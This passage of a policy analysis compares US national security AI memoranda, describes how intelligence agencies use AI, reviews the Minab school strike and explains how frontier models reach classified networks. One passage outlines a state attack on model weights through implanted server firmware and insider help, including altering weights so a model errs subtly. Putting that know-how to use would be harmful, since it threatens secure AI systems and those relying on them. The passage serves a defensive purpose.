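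The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) carried out section 4.2 of NSM-25, and Trump's rescission of "associated guidance" removed it too. NSPM-11 orders OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to replace it.

The loss of the coordination group matters less inside the IC than outside it. ODNI already ran a council of chief AI officers from all 18 IC organisations, which ExecutiveGov (2024) described six months before Biden signed NSM-25. That council does not depend on the memorandum. But the coordination group also included the departments of State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, and ODNI and DOD were jointly responsible for running it.

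The Committee on National Security Systems may take over some of this work. According to the White House, Trump re-established the committee a week after NSPM-11, with the power to issue binding security directives to everyone who owns or operates a national security system. The coordination group could only consider ways to harmonize policy. But the committee deals mainly with cybersecurity, so it might pay little attention to questions such as whether two agencies should train their analysts in the same way.

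**Talent.** Biden's committee was supposed to write common procedures for hiring and keeping AI specialists in national security work. Trump kept the aim, but each agency now uses its special hiring and pay powers separately. Biden also mentioned faster security clearances, which NSPM-11 leaves out, though agencies can still speed them up on their own.

**Annual reports.** NSM-25 required seven departments and offices, including ODNI on behalf of the IC, to report to the president each year on every task, including those in the classified annex. The reports were to continue for at least five years after the first. Only one round fell due before Trump cancelled the requirement, and the next would have come about six weeks later. NSPM-11 requires annual reviews of some policies and written notice of exceptions to the contract rules, but no regular report on whether agencies have carried out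 the president's orders.

### What is new

The Action Plan's main addition is the comparison of AI adoption in the United States and rival countries. NSM-25 included a one-off study of the private AI industry's competitive position, led by the president's economic adviser, but nothing on how widely rival governments use AI. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the comparison either. Only the plan calls for it, so DOD could drop it without disobeying any published order.

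NSPM-11 adds four things for the intelligence agencies. One is the duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's principles.

Another is a set of joint exchanges for data and AI models, which must work across several "enclaves", or separately secured parts of government networks. If the NGA trained a model to find missile launchers in satellite pictures, for example, a DIA analyst on another network might be able to find and use it. At present an agency may not know that another has solved the same problem. Biden had also wanted agencies to share AI tools, but mostly through guidance on making their systems compatible. The exchanges are more concrete, but they raise a risk that Biden listed in NSM-25 as "data spillage". A model trained on secret material can reveal some of it to users not cleared to see it.

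The third addition is a common *AI for National Security Curriculum*. NSM-25 required agencies to identify training opportunities. It also required the risk framework to make each agency provide enough training for proper use of AI, with further requirements for "high-impact" uses that could create significant risks. Biden did not order a single shared programme, but the DNI and the Secretary of Defense must now develop and carry out one, covering how to use AI within the rules, what current models can do and where they fail. This may be the best remaining place to teach analysts about relying too heavily on a model's answers, although the memorandum does not name that problem.

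The last is an *AI National Security Strategic Reserve* of experts from outside government who can help when needed. Cara Labrador of IAPS had wanted members of such a reserve to have security clearances already, but NSPM-11 does not say whether they will. The Office of Personnel Management leads the task with help from Homeland Security, while the DNI is only consulted. The office need only "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve within 120 days, so a planning meeting might be enough to comply.

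### Due dates

Eleven items in NSPM-11 have deadlines.

| Due | Item | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Updated directive on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of Defense |
| 3 September 2026 | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| 3 September 2026 | Classified annex | Nobody named |
| 3 September 2026 | Roadmap for access to advanced computing, including secure facilities and a test range | President's science adviser and OMB |
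| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Faster procurement from several vendors | Secretary of Defense, DNI and heads of agencies with IC units |
| 3 October 2026 | Partnerships to secure American frontier AI | Secretaries of Defense and Energy, DNI and NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Data and model exchanges begun | DNI, Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Work on the talent reserve begun | Office of Personnel Management |
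| 3 October 2026 | Curriculum | DNI and Secretary of Defense |
| 3 October 2026 | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | DNI, Secretary of Defense and NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA, and DNI |

The DNI shares responsibility for six of the seven October items, a lot of work for an office that was losing staff and changing directors that summer.

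Trump cancelled the old risk framework immediately but gave officials 90 days to write its replacement. During that time, agencies were still bound by the Constitution, statutes and whatever internal rules had survived, but they had no published presidential framework for deciding which uses of AI were too dangerous. Trump could have avoided this gap by delaying the repeal until the new policy was ready.

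### Bureaucracy or safeguards?

The White House makes three criticisms of NSM-25. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and the accompanying *Fact Sheet* says NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

The complaint about bureaucracy is partly justified. NSM-25 required many committees, inventories and reports. The NSA, NGA and DIA each had to send a report to both ODNI and DOD, which each had to attach all three in full to their own reports to the president, so he would receive every document twice. But Biden also used the memorandum to order faster purchasing and faster approval of AI for classified systems, so it was not simply an obstacle to adoption. NSPM-11 creates paperwork too, since four senior White House officials must review the joint strategy on risk and assurance before anyone can publish it.

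The evidence for "ideological mandates" is weaker. NSM-25 lists discrimination and bias as one of nine kinds of risk, and often mentions human rights. Some of that reflects political values, but some concerns accuracy. A face-matching system that performs badly on one ethnic group will lead intelligence officers to pursue the wrong people, which would be a problem under either president.

Biden had asked for purchasing rules that gave the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and kept the market competitive. But Anthropic's Claude became the first commercial language model approved for classified networks, as Breaking Defense reported, and NSM-25 had no rule against a supplier switching off its product. The White House can therefore fairly say that the memorandum failed to prevent dependence on single vendors. The memorandum's text does not support the stronger claim that it fostered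 this dependence, and Trump was president for all but the first three months that NSM-25 was in force.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has no framework to protect basic rights. The old framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra precautions for others. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable, but it does order a new governance policy within 90 days, which EPIC's statement doesn't mention. Whether safeguards are weaker in the long run depends on that policy.

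EPIC also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. NSM-25 used the broader legal term "United States persons" in discussing personal data in AI training. NSPM-11 applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot remove noncitizens' protections, but an official who reads it quickly might think that a permanent resident's data needs less care.

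Others in Washington also disagreed about the memorandum. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. In Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the updated military policies and the expansion of technical talent.

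Commentators disagree about NSPM-11 partly because they compared it with different policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared it with NSM-25 and described a shift in priority from governance to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it mainly with Trump's own 2025 policies and saw a turn towards caution. Both readings can be true, but Klare goes too far in treating the emphasis on testing as a departure from earlier guidance. NSM-25 had required testing of high-impact systems, and the Action Plan had recommended an assurance standard for the IC.

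The Council on Foreign Relations published separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Both fall between the positions of the White House and its critics, but they emphasise different things. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, saw the memo as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government cannot build for itself. In his account, the government adopts AI quickly but also builds the means to check it, through contract terms, standard tests and a test range.

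Biden gave classified tests of frontier models to the NSA and the Energy Department, and explicitly left agencies to evaluate any model they wanted to use for national security. Nguyen was therefore only partly right to argue that Biden had sent frontier-model testing to a civilian standards body and that Trump was bringing it in-house. NSPM-11 adds a common set of testing methods.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write Biden's policies, found "more continuity than change", and Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break". Their assessments fit the goals better than the procedures. Both presidents wanted faster purchasing, better tools, more AI specialists, tested systems and humans accountable for the results, but Trump removed the coordination group, the annual reports and the published risk rules all at once.

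Horowitz thought the larger problem was trust. A system that relies on commanders and agency heads to use AI responsibly works only if they respect the limits that courts and Congress set, and he doubted that many people trusted this White House to do so. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the money for independent evaluation.

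## How do intelligence agencies use AI in analysis, and does it help?

American intelligence agencies use AI mostly to process raw material. Software finds objects in satellite pictures, translates foreign languages and sorts intercepted messages. Language models that draft assessments or check an analyst's argument are newer, and much of what officials have described is still only planned. AI speeds up some of this work, but it is harder to say whether it improves the final judgements, because officials give figures for users and speed but hardly ever for errors.

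NSPM-11 instructs agencies to find missions where AI would help, including intelligence analysis, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Several agencies already had years of experience with AI by June 2026, though.

### What the agencies have confirmed

The NGA has published the most numbers. Its Maven programme uses computer vision, software trained to recognise objects in images. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that Maven had over 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reported that the director at the time put the number of users at 20,000 in May 2025, so it grew by about half in ten months. Not all of these users are intelligence analysts. The NGA's workforce is just over 15,000, so roughly half of the users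 or more must work elsewhere, many of them in military commands.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, gives a much higher figure of roughly 80,000 users for the Maven Smart System. This map-based platform, built mainly by the software company Palantir, displays Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. CSIS started from the figure of 20,000 and applied Palantir's claim that users double every six months. At that rate there would have been over 60,000 by March 2026, twice what Markham reported. The NGA's programme and the Smart System overlap only partly, which may explain some of the gap. But unlike Markham's figure, which is an agency's own count, the CSIS estimate depends on a supplier's claim about its growth.

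Markham also said that automated tools, such as those that spot changes between two images of the same place, do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Bredenkamp, the NGA's current director, told Congress that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If basic work grew as fast as the data, the tools would have to do about 77 percent of it to keep the human workload at its current level.

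Some NGA products already reach readers without being "touched by human hands", and the agency puts a standard label on each of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*. A wider plan for using AI across the intelligence cycle was still forthcoming in May 2026, when Bredenkamp said the NGA did not intend to abandon human analysts for machines, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

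The CIA has said more about its AI ambitions than about who uses its tools. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The number of projects is a weak measure of adoption, since a project can be anything from a prototype to a tool people use every day. The report is also hard to assess, because Ellis did not say whether an officer reviewed the text before it went out. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement, which goes further than Ellis's statement as Defense One reported it.

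In April, the CIA was still planning its drafting tools. Ellis wanted AI "coworkers" on the agency's analytic platforms to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor reported a two-year target. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, accepted that there would be mistakes and said the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

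The NSA already uses AI to help process language, search networks for cyber threats and monitor its own analysts, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, which says the public knows little else about the agency's use of AI. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that in September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was also "looking at how to use" AI to sort much more of what it collects. He said analysts would probably soon use it to evaluate scattered pieces of information, which now takes days or weeks. The deputy director, Tim Kosiba, promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output, ExecutiveGov reported. But he was talking about compliance with the law, and an analyst who follows every surveillance rule can still accept a wrong translation.

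DIA director James Adams wants to organise data so that machines can take over analysts' rote tasks, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, but he gave no figures for how far this has gone. William Adkins, the NRO's second-in-command, said that his agency uses AI to test spacecraft and calibrate equipment, and that it does not have enough people to go through all the imagery its customers want.

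ODNI's best-known contribution is research. Its research agency, IARPA, set up a programme called REASON to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. The software is supposed to point out relevant evidence the analyst missed and weak steps in the argument, and leave the writing to the analyst. This is a more cautious design than a drafting tool, because the analyst forms a view before seeing the software's comments. But REASON is a research programme, so analysts may not have the software yet.

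### From raw reports to a finished assessment

*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves, so they rely on others to watch it and interpret what they see. An analyst who uses a model delegates part of that job again but remains responsible for the result.

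This example returns to the earlier question of whether a foreign company is about to train a much larger AI model, which a presidential adviser wants answered. The details are invented, but the standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out nine tradecraft standards for the IC's analysis.

Suppose an agency intercepts 10,000 messages, of which 100 matter. No analyst has time to read them all, so a triage tool scores each message and flags the ones that look relevant. It catches 95 percent of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

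| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other messages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The analyst now has 590 messages to read instead of 10,000, a 94 percent reduction, but only 95 of them, or 16 percent, matter. The share is this low even though the tool is right 95 percent of the time, because it wrongly flags 5 percent of the irrelevant messages, and these far outnumber the important ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 had mattered, the same tool would have flagged about 509, and fewer than 2 percent of those would have been useful.

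The five missed messages are the bigger problem, because nobody will look at them. The analyst could read a random sample from the unflagged pile, but even a sample of 500 has about a 76 percent chance of containing none of the five. The misses also may not be random. People with something to hide use slang and code words, and a tool trained on ordinary messages is likely to do worst on those. The analyst can set the tool to flag more messages, which will also produce more false alarms, or run a second search by sender instead of by content. The first tradecraft standard requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, so the assessment should mention what the tool tends to miss if that could change the answer.

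Next, a language model translates the flagged messages. It translates one Chinese message as "We will have the machines running by the festival." Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so the model had to supply "we". If the right word is "they", the message may be about a customer's data centre. A linguist checks the original wherever the judgement depends on a sentence like this, and the rest of the 590 translations can be checked less closely.

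Meanwhile, computer vision software counts 40 new cooling units on the roof of the company's data centre. An imagery analyst checks the date of the picture and whether the software counted any ventilation equipment by mistake, and compares the site with earlier images. The analyst can use the count to estimate how much power the building can use, but not to determine what the chips inside will do.

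The analyst then asks a search tool what the agency already knows about the company. The model returns a summary citing three reports that all mention a large training run in spring. The analyst opens each report to check that it exists and supports the summary, and then to see where its information came from. Two of the reports repeat the third, which came from a single engineer. A model that counts documents would treat this one source as three confirmations.

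Now the model drafts a key judgement: "The company will likely begin training a much larger model by April." Under the directive's standard on uncertainty, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The analyst has to check whether the evidence supports that range, since the model may have picked the word only because finished reports often use it. Confidence is separate from probability, so the analyst might think the event is likely but have low confidence in this estimate because so much of it depends on one engineer. The draft also has to separate what the IC knows (the company bought cooling units) from what the analyst assumes (it bought them for training).

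The analyst can now use the model to generate a competing explanation, because another standard requires analysts to consider alternatives. In the model's alternative, the company may be preparing to rent out computing power to other businesses. Training one very large model requires extremely fast connections between thousands of chips, while many small rental jobs do not, so a message about orders for networking equipment would do more to distinguish the two explanations than another picture of the roof. The analyst goes back to the flagged messages, finds one such order, and keeps the judgment at "likely" with moderate confidence.

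Finally, a tool like the one Ellis described could check the draft against the tradecraft standards. It could flag a source that has no description, or a judgement that differs from last year's without an explanation. It would be less useful for deciding whether the engineer is lying. Senior analysts review the text before it goes to the adviser, and they need to know which parts a model contributed so they know what to ask about.

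### Measurements and experiments

The case for using AI to save time is strong when analysts have to search through images. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Without software, nobody would look at most of these images, so even an imperfect tool helps. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled spending 97 percent of the time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

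Officials' figures on how much time AI saves are limited evidence of how much it helps analysts. Markham said that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases". That is the best result the commands reported, not an average, and it comes without an error rate. In a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, an anonymous NGA official claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official's numbers also concern targeting, where the goal is to find things and choose weapons, so they don't show how much time AI would save a political analyst trying to work out what a foreign leader intends.

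CSIS considers the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, a series held in 2023 and 2024, the most striking public measure of what the Smart System can do. In these exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But the 20 soldiers did not face a real enemy trying to deceive them, and some of the 2,000 may have done work that the exercise left out. The comparison also measures output per person rather than accuracy, and CSIS offers no error rates to support its view that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor".

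Controlled experiments provide better evidence, though the best-known ones tested members of the public using older models. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some used a language model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others used one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both groups with a stronger model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group.

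Oddly, the deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. Perhaps talking a question through helps even when the advice is flawed, or perhaps people ignored the worst advice. The result is some evidence that an overconfident model doesn't necessarily make its users perform worse. But the experiment had only six questions, and one of them produced extreme results that affected the estimates.

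*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) compared language models working alone with people on 200 forecasting questions and found that expert forecasters beat the best model. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result doesn't show how well current ones forecast. Forecasting questions are also easier to score than many intelligence questions because their answers eventually become known. An agency may never find out whether its estimate of a foreign leader's intentions was right, in which case it cannot score the analyst or the model.

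Horowitz and Kahn ran the most relevant experiment on over-reliance, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

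If this pattern holds for analysts, a short introductory course could move them from distrust to excessive trust. The shared curriculum in NSPM-11 would therefore need to give people enough practice with a model's failures. However, the participants were ordinary adults, and an imagery analyst with ten years' experience has other reasons to doubt a machine. Public trials with working analysts, realistic questions and current models are scarce, and they would be better evidence of whether AI helps than user counts are.

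### Weighing speed against the risks

A language model can cite a report that does not exist, or cite a real one for a claim it does not contain. This is the easiest risk to deal with, because software can check whether a cited report is in the database, and the analyst can open it to check the claim. An accurate measure of the time saved would subtract the time spent checking. If a model writes a draft in five minutes that would have taken an analyst six hours, and checking takes four hours, the agency has saved about two hours.

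False confidence is harder to catch because readers tend to take fluent prose as a sign of understanding, and a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A human colleague who knows little about a topic often shows it by hesitating or writing a thin paragraph. The tradecraft standards help somewhat by making the analyst justify each expression of probability, but they were designed for drafts whose authors could explain their reasoning.

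A third risk is that using the same model makes agencies' assessments more alike. The IC has several agencies that study the same subjects, partly so that they can disagree. In 2002, when most of the IC judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and it was right. If every agency drafts with the same model, the model's first framing of a question may shape all of their assessments, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Schoenegger and colleagues did not find consistent evidence that their participants' forecasts became less diverse. The worry is still reasonable, because those participants answered a few questions once, whereas analysts would use the same tool daily for years. Using several models should help, though models trained on much the same text can share the same mistakes.

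Junior analysts learn by writing bad drafts and having a senior colleague critique them in detail. If a model writes the first draft, the junior analyst gets less of that practice, and in ten years the agency may have fewer people who can notice when the model is wrong.

Supporters of faster adoption argue that AI could make analysts' work easier to audit. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report today leaves out most of that work, including the hypotheses considered and the biases weighed. AI tools could record each step as it happens in a searchable log. That would be an improvement, particularly after a failure, when investigators want to know what the analyst saw. But the log would have to record what actually drove the judgement, because an explanation that a model writes afterwards would not be much use.

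*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes going further and running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, with people and AI working as a team. This could shorten the wait for an answer considerably. But people often catch mistakes when work passes from one stage to the next. In the invented case above, a linguist corrects "we" before the analyst builds a judgement on it. If the stages run at the same time, the wrong word may reach the adviser's briefing before the linguist corrects it.

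Doing nothing is also risky. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices. Slow analysis can also harm people, since a warning that arrives after an attack is useless. It is probably sensible to adopt AI quickly for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as translation and search, and more slowly for key judgements. The agencies have roughly followed this order so far, although under Ellis's plans AI would soon help with drafting too.

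### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

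The strike matters here because a target list is a product of intelligence analysis. Somebody has to judge what a building is for and keep that judgement up to date. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

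*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an early account, cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. They said the school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources identified the school, but human analysts missed these signs or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible, but reviewers send a target for closer examination by computer vision only if they notice something unusual, and reviewers with outdated files had little reason to send this one.

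Three sources later told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that there were flaws in the target databases that the DIA oversees. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws and described its analysts' work as thorough.

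Other reports give AI a larger role in the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found three contributing factors: old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline goes further than that finding, because reliance on the system was only one of the three factors. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes that a human made the final decision.

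These accounts are mostly compatible. If the database listed the whole compound as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed and still made a wrong recommendation. "Recommended" could also mean either that Maven moved an old target up the list or that it proposed a new one, which would be a much more serious software failure. The role of language models is uncertain too. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude powered that part of the Smart System, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know in June what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

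No official finding has settled the matter. Investigators gave their results to US Central Command in April, KEYT reported, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that by October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

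Over-reliance on AI is therefore a possible explanation, but nobody outside the investigation can confirm it. If CNN's sources are right, it is also incomplete, because officers who trusted the system's targets were also ignoring automated warnings. Haste would explain both the trust and the ignored warnings. Jack Shanahan, the first uniformed director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that people might rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

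The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want more automation as a remedy, such as a tool that compares each target with public maps and flags conflicts for a person to review. It would be cheap and might well have found the school. But the officers in CNN's account went ahead despite warnings, so a new alert would help only if it blocked the strike until someone had dealt with it.

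## How do agencies get frontier models onto classified networks?

Before an analyst can use a frontier model on a classified network, an agency has to agree terms with a supplier, vet the company, approve the system, copy the model into an isolated network and connect it to the agency's data. Much of this work must be repeated for each new version. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company's lawsuits against the government made many dates and technical details public. Agencies across defence and intelligence were already using its model, Claude, when DOD ordered its removal in March 2026 after a disagreement about two uses of the model.

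### From public release to a classified screen

An agency can buy a model from its developer or get it through a contractor whose platform the agency has already approved. The contractor route is usually quicker for a new supplier. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a March 2026 court order. Negotiations can take months. DOD and Anthropic exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 without reaching a deal, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

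A company that will support classified projects also needs a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of DOD, checks who owns and controls the company and whether its key managers can hold clearances. Vetting Anthropic took 18 months. A new supplier that applied in January 2027 and waited as long would get its clearance in July 2028, when the model it first offered would be badly out of date.

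The government separately approves the cloud service that runs the model. In June 2025, DOD and the General Services Administration cleared Claude for FedRAMP High and for DOD's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest cloud ratings for unclassified data, including sensitive data that the government restricts but does not classify. Secret data needs Impact Level 6, and intelligence agencies approve their own top-secret systems.

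A senior official then decides whether to sign an *authorization to operate*, which means accepting the remaining risk of running a particular system for a particular purpose. Some of the evidence for that decision comes from testing. For each new Claude model, cloud providers and DOD run security tests and their own evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. Agencies also cause delays by repeating each other's reviews, since an official who will have to answer for a failure may not want to rely on another agency's work.

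Next, staff move the model's very large files onto the isolated network, either on approved storage devices or through a *cross-domain solution*, equipment that inspects data as it passes between networks of different secrecy levels. Inspection can find malicious code in a file, but it cannot show how the model will behave, because that depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read directly. The isolated network also needs enough AI chips to run the model.

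The model's training data doesn't include the agency's own reports, so agencies usually add a search tool that finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the analyst's question. The tool has to enforce access rules. Two analysts with top-secret clearances may work on different programmes, and a badly designed tool could give one of them a summary of a source that only the other is allowed to know about. Sorting out the labels and permissions on decades of files may well take longer than installing the model.

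Models take longer to update than ordinary software. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model, so it has to train a complete replacement, which then goes through testing, approval and transfer again. An analyst may therefore have a better model on a phone at home than on a computer at work. Trump ordered new purchasing procedures in section 4(a) of NSPM-11 to close this "capability gap" with the public.

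Some agencies can move much faster. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and the NSA began deploying it around the middle of that month, according to news reports cited by the California court. But Anthropic already had its clearance, and the NSA may have used Mythos on an unclassified network. The contrast with 18 months still suggests that vetting a new company takes longer than approving another model from a company already vetted. If so, new purchasing procedures will bring in more vendors only if DOD also speeds up facility clearances.

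### Guarding the weights

The Action Plan calls for high-security data centres partly to protect model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it anywhere, remove its safeguards and study it for weaknesses. The theft could also expose any secret material that an agency used to train the model further.

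Copying a model's weights can be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than nine days, giving the security team far more time to notice. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from Commerce's standards institute (NIST) and CAISI, mentions such limits as an option for high-security centres.

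The threats in their draft also show how a capable state might attack. For example, a foreign intelligence service could plant code in a server's baseboard management controller before delivery. Administrators use this small processor to restart and repair the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, so the code survives even if the operator wipes the server and reinstalls everything. Months later, the service could use the code to reach the machines that hold the model's weights, with help from a recruited contractor who explains how the monitoring works. It could then copy the weights, or alter them so that the model makes subtle mistakes on one subject. Isolating the network makes it harder to get data out, but it doesn't stop tampered hardware or a disloyal employee.

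In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the third can probably stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The fifth is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The protection the White House asked for in the Action Plan is close to the fifth level, although the plan did not adopt RAND's scale.

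The official standards are at an early stage. NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the draft as implementing the plan's call for standards. That description is generous, because Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, staff vetting and the site's wider supply chain to a parallel project. Their recommendations are basic, such as logging every query, checking every user and device continuously, and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into use. They acknowledge that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centre security.

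A quicker approach might be to adapt the security catalogues that agencies already use, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends. According to the paper, existing rules concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. But machines in a cluster that trains AI models also exchange an enormous amount of traffic with each other, and an intruder already inside could hide in it.

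NIST's guidelines do not normally bind national security systems. A week after NSPM-11, however, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of those systems, which makes relevant NIST standards a minimum for them unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. A finished AI data-centre standard could therefore apply to classified facilities. The current draft mostly lists threats, so it would give the committee little to enforce.

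### Classified clouds and computing power

NSPM-12 may not bring common security settings to the clouds that hold the most sensitive intelligence. It gave the committee until 10 October 2026 to ask the companies that host national security systems for recommended settings. The White House excluded clouds that support "compartmented intelligence missions", meaning work that only people approved for a specific programme may see. It also left the CIA and the committee to negotiate over the commercial cloud service that the CIA provides to other agencies. There are good reasons to limit who knows how intelligence clouds work, but without common settings, an agency that has approved a model on one cloud may have to repeat the review on another.

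NSPM-12 also calls for a report on secret and top-secret cloud services by 10 September, but this task concerns civilian agencies outside the IC. The memorandum is still relevant to companies that run classified clouds because, according to The National Law Review, it also applies to contractors that own or operate national security systems for an agency.

The computing roadmap in section 4(b) of NSPM-11 is meant to ensure that classified networks have enough capacity to run new models. The roadmap is only a plan, so officials could meet the deadline without building anything. The White House also made its test range, where agencies could try out AI systems for national security uses, conditional on available funding.

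The shared exchanges for data and models in section 4(f) will depend on cross-domain equipment, because users on separate networks have to reach them. Under NSPM-12, the director of the NSA develops the requirements for that equipment and tests products before approval. The director also helps set up the exchanges. Having one office do both could speed up the exchanges, but a backlog at the NSA would delay everyone.

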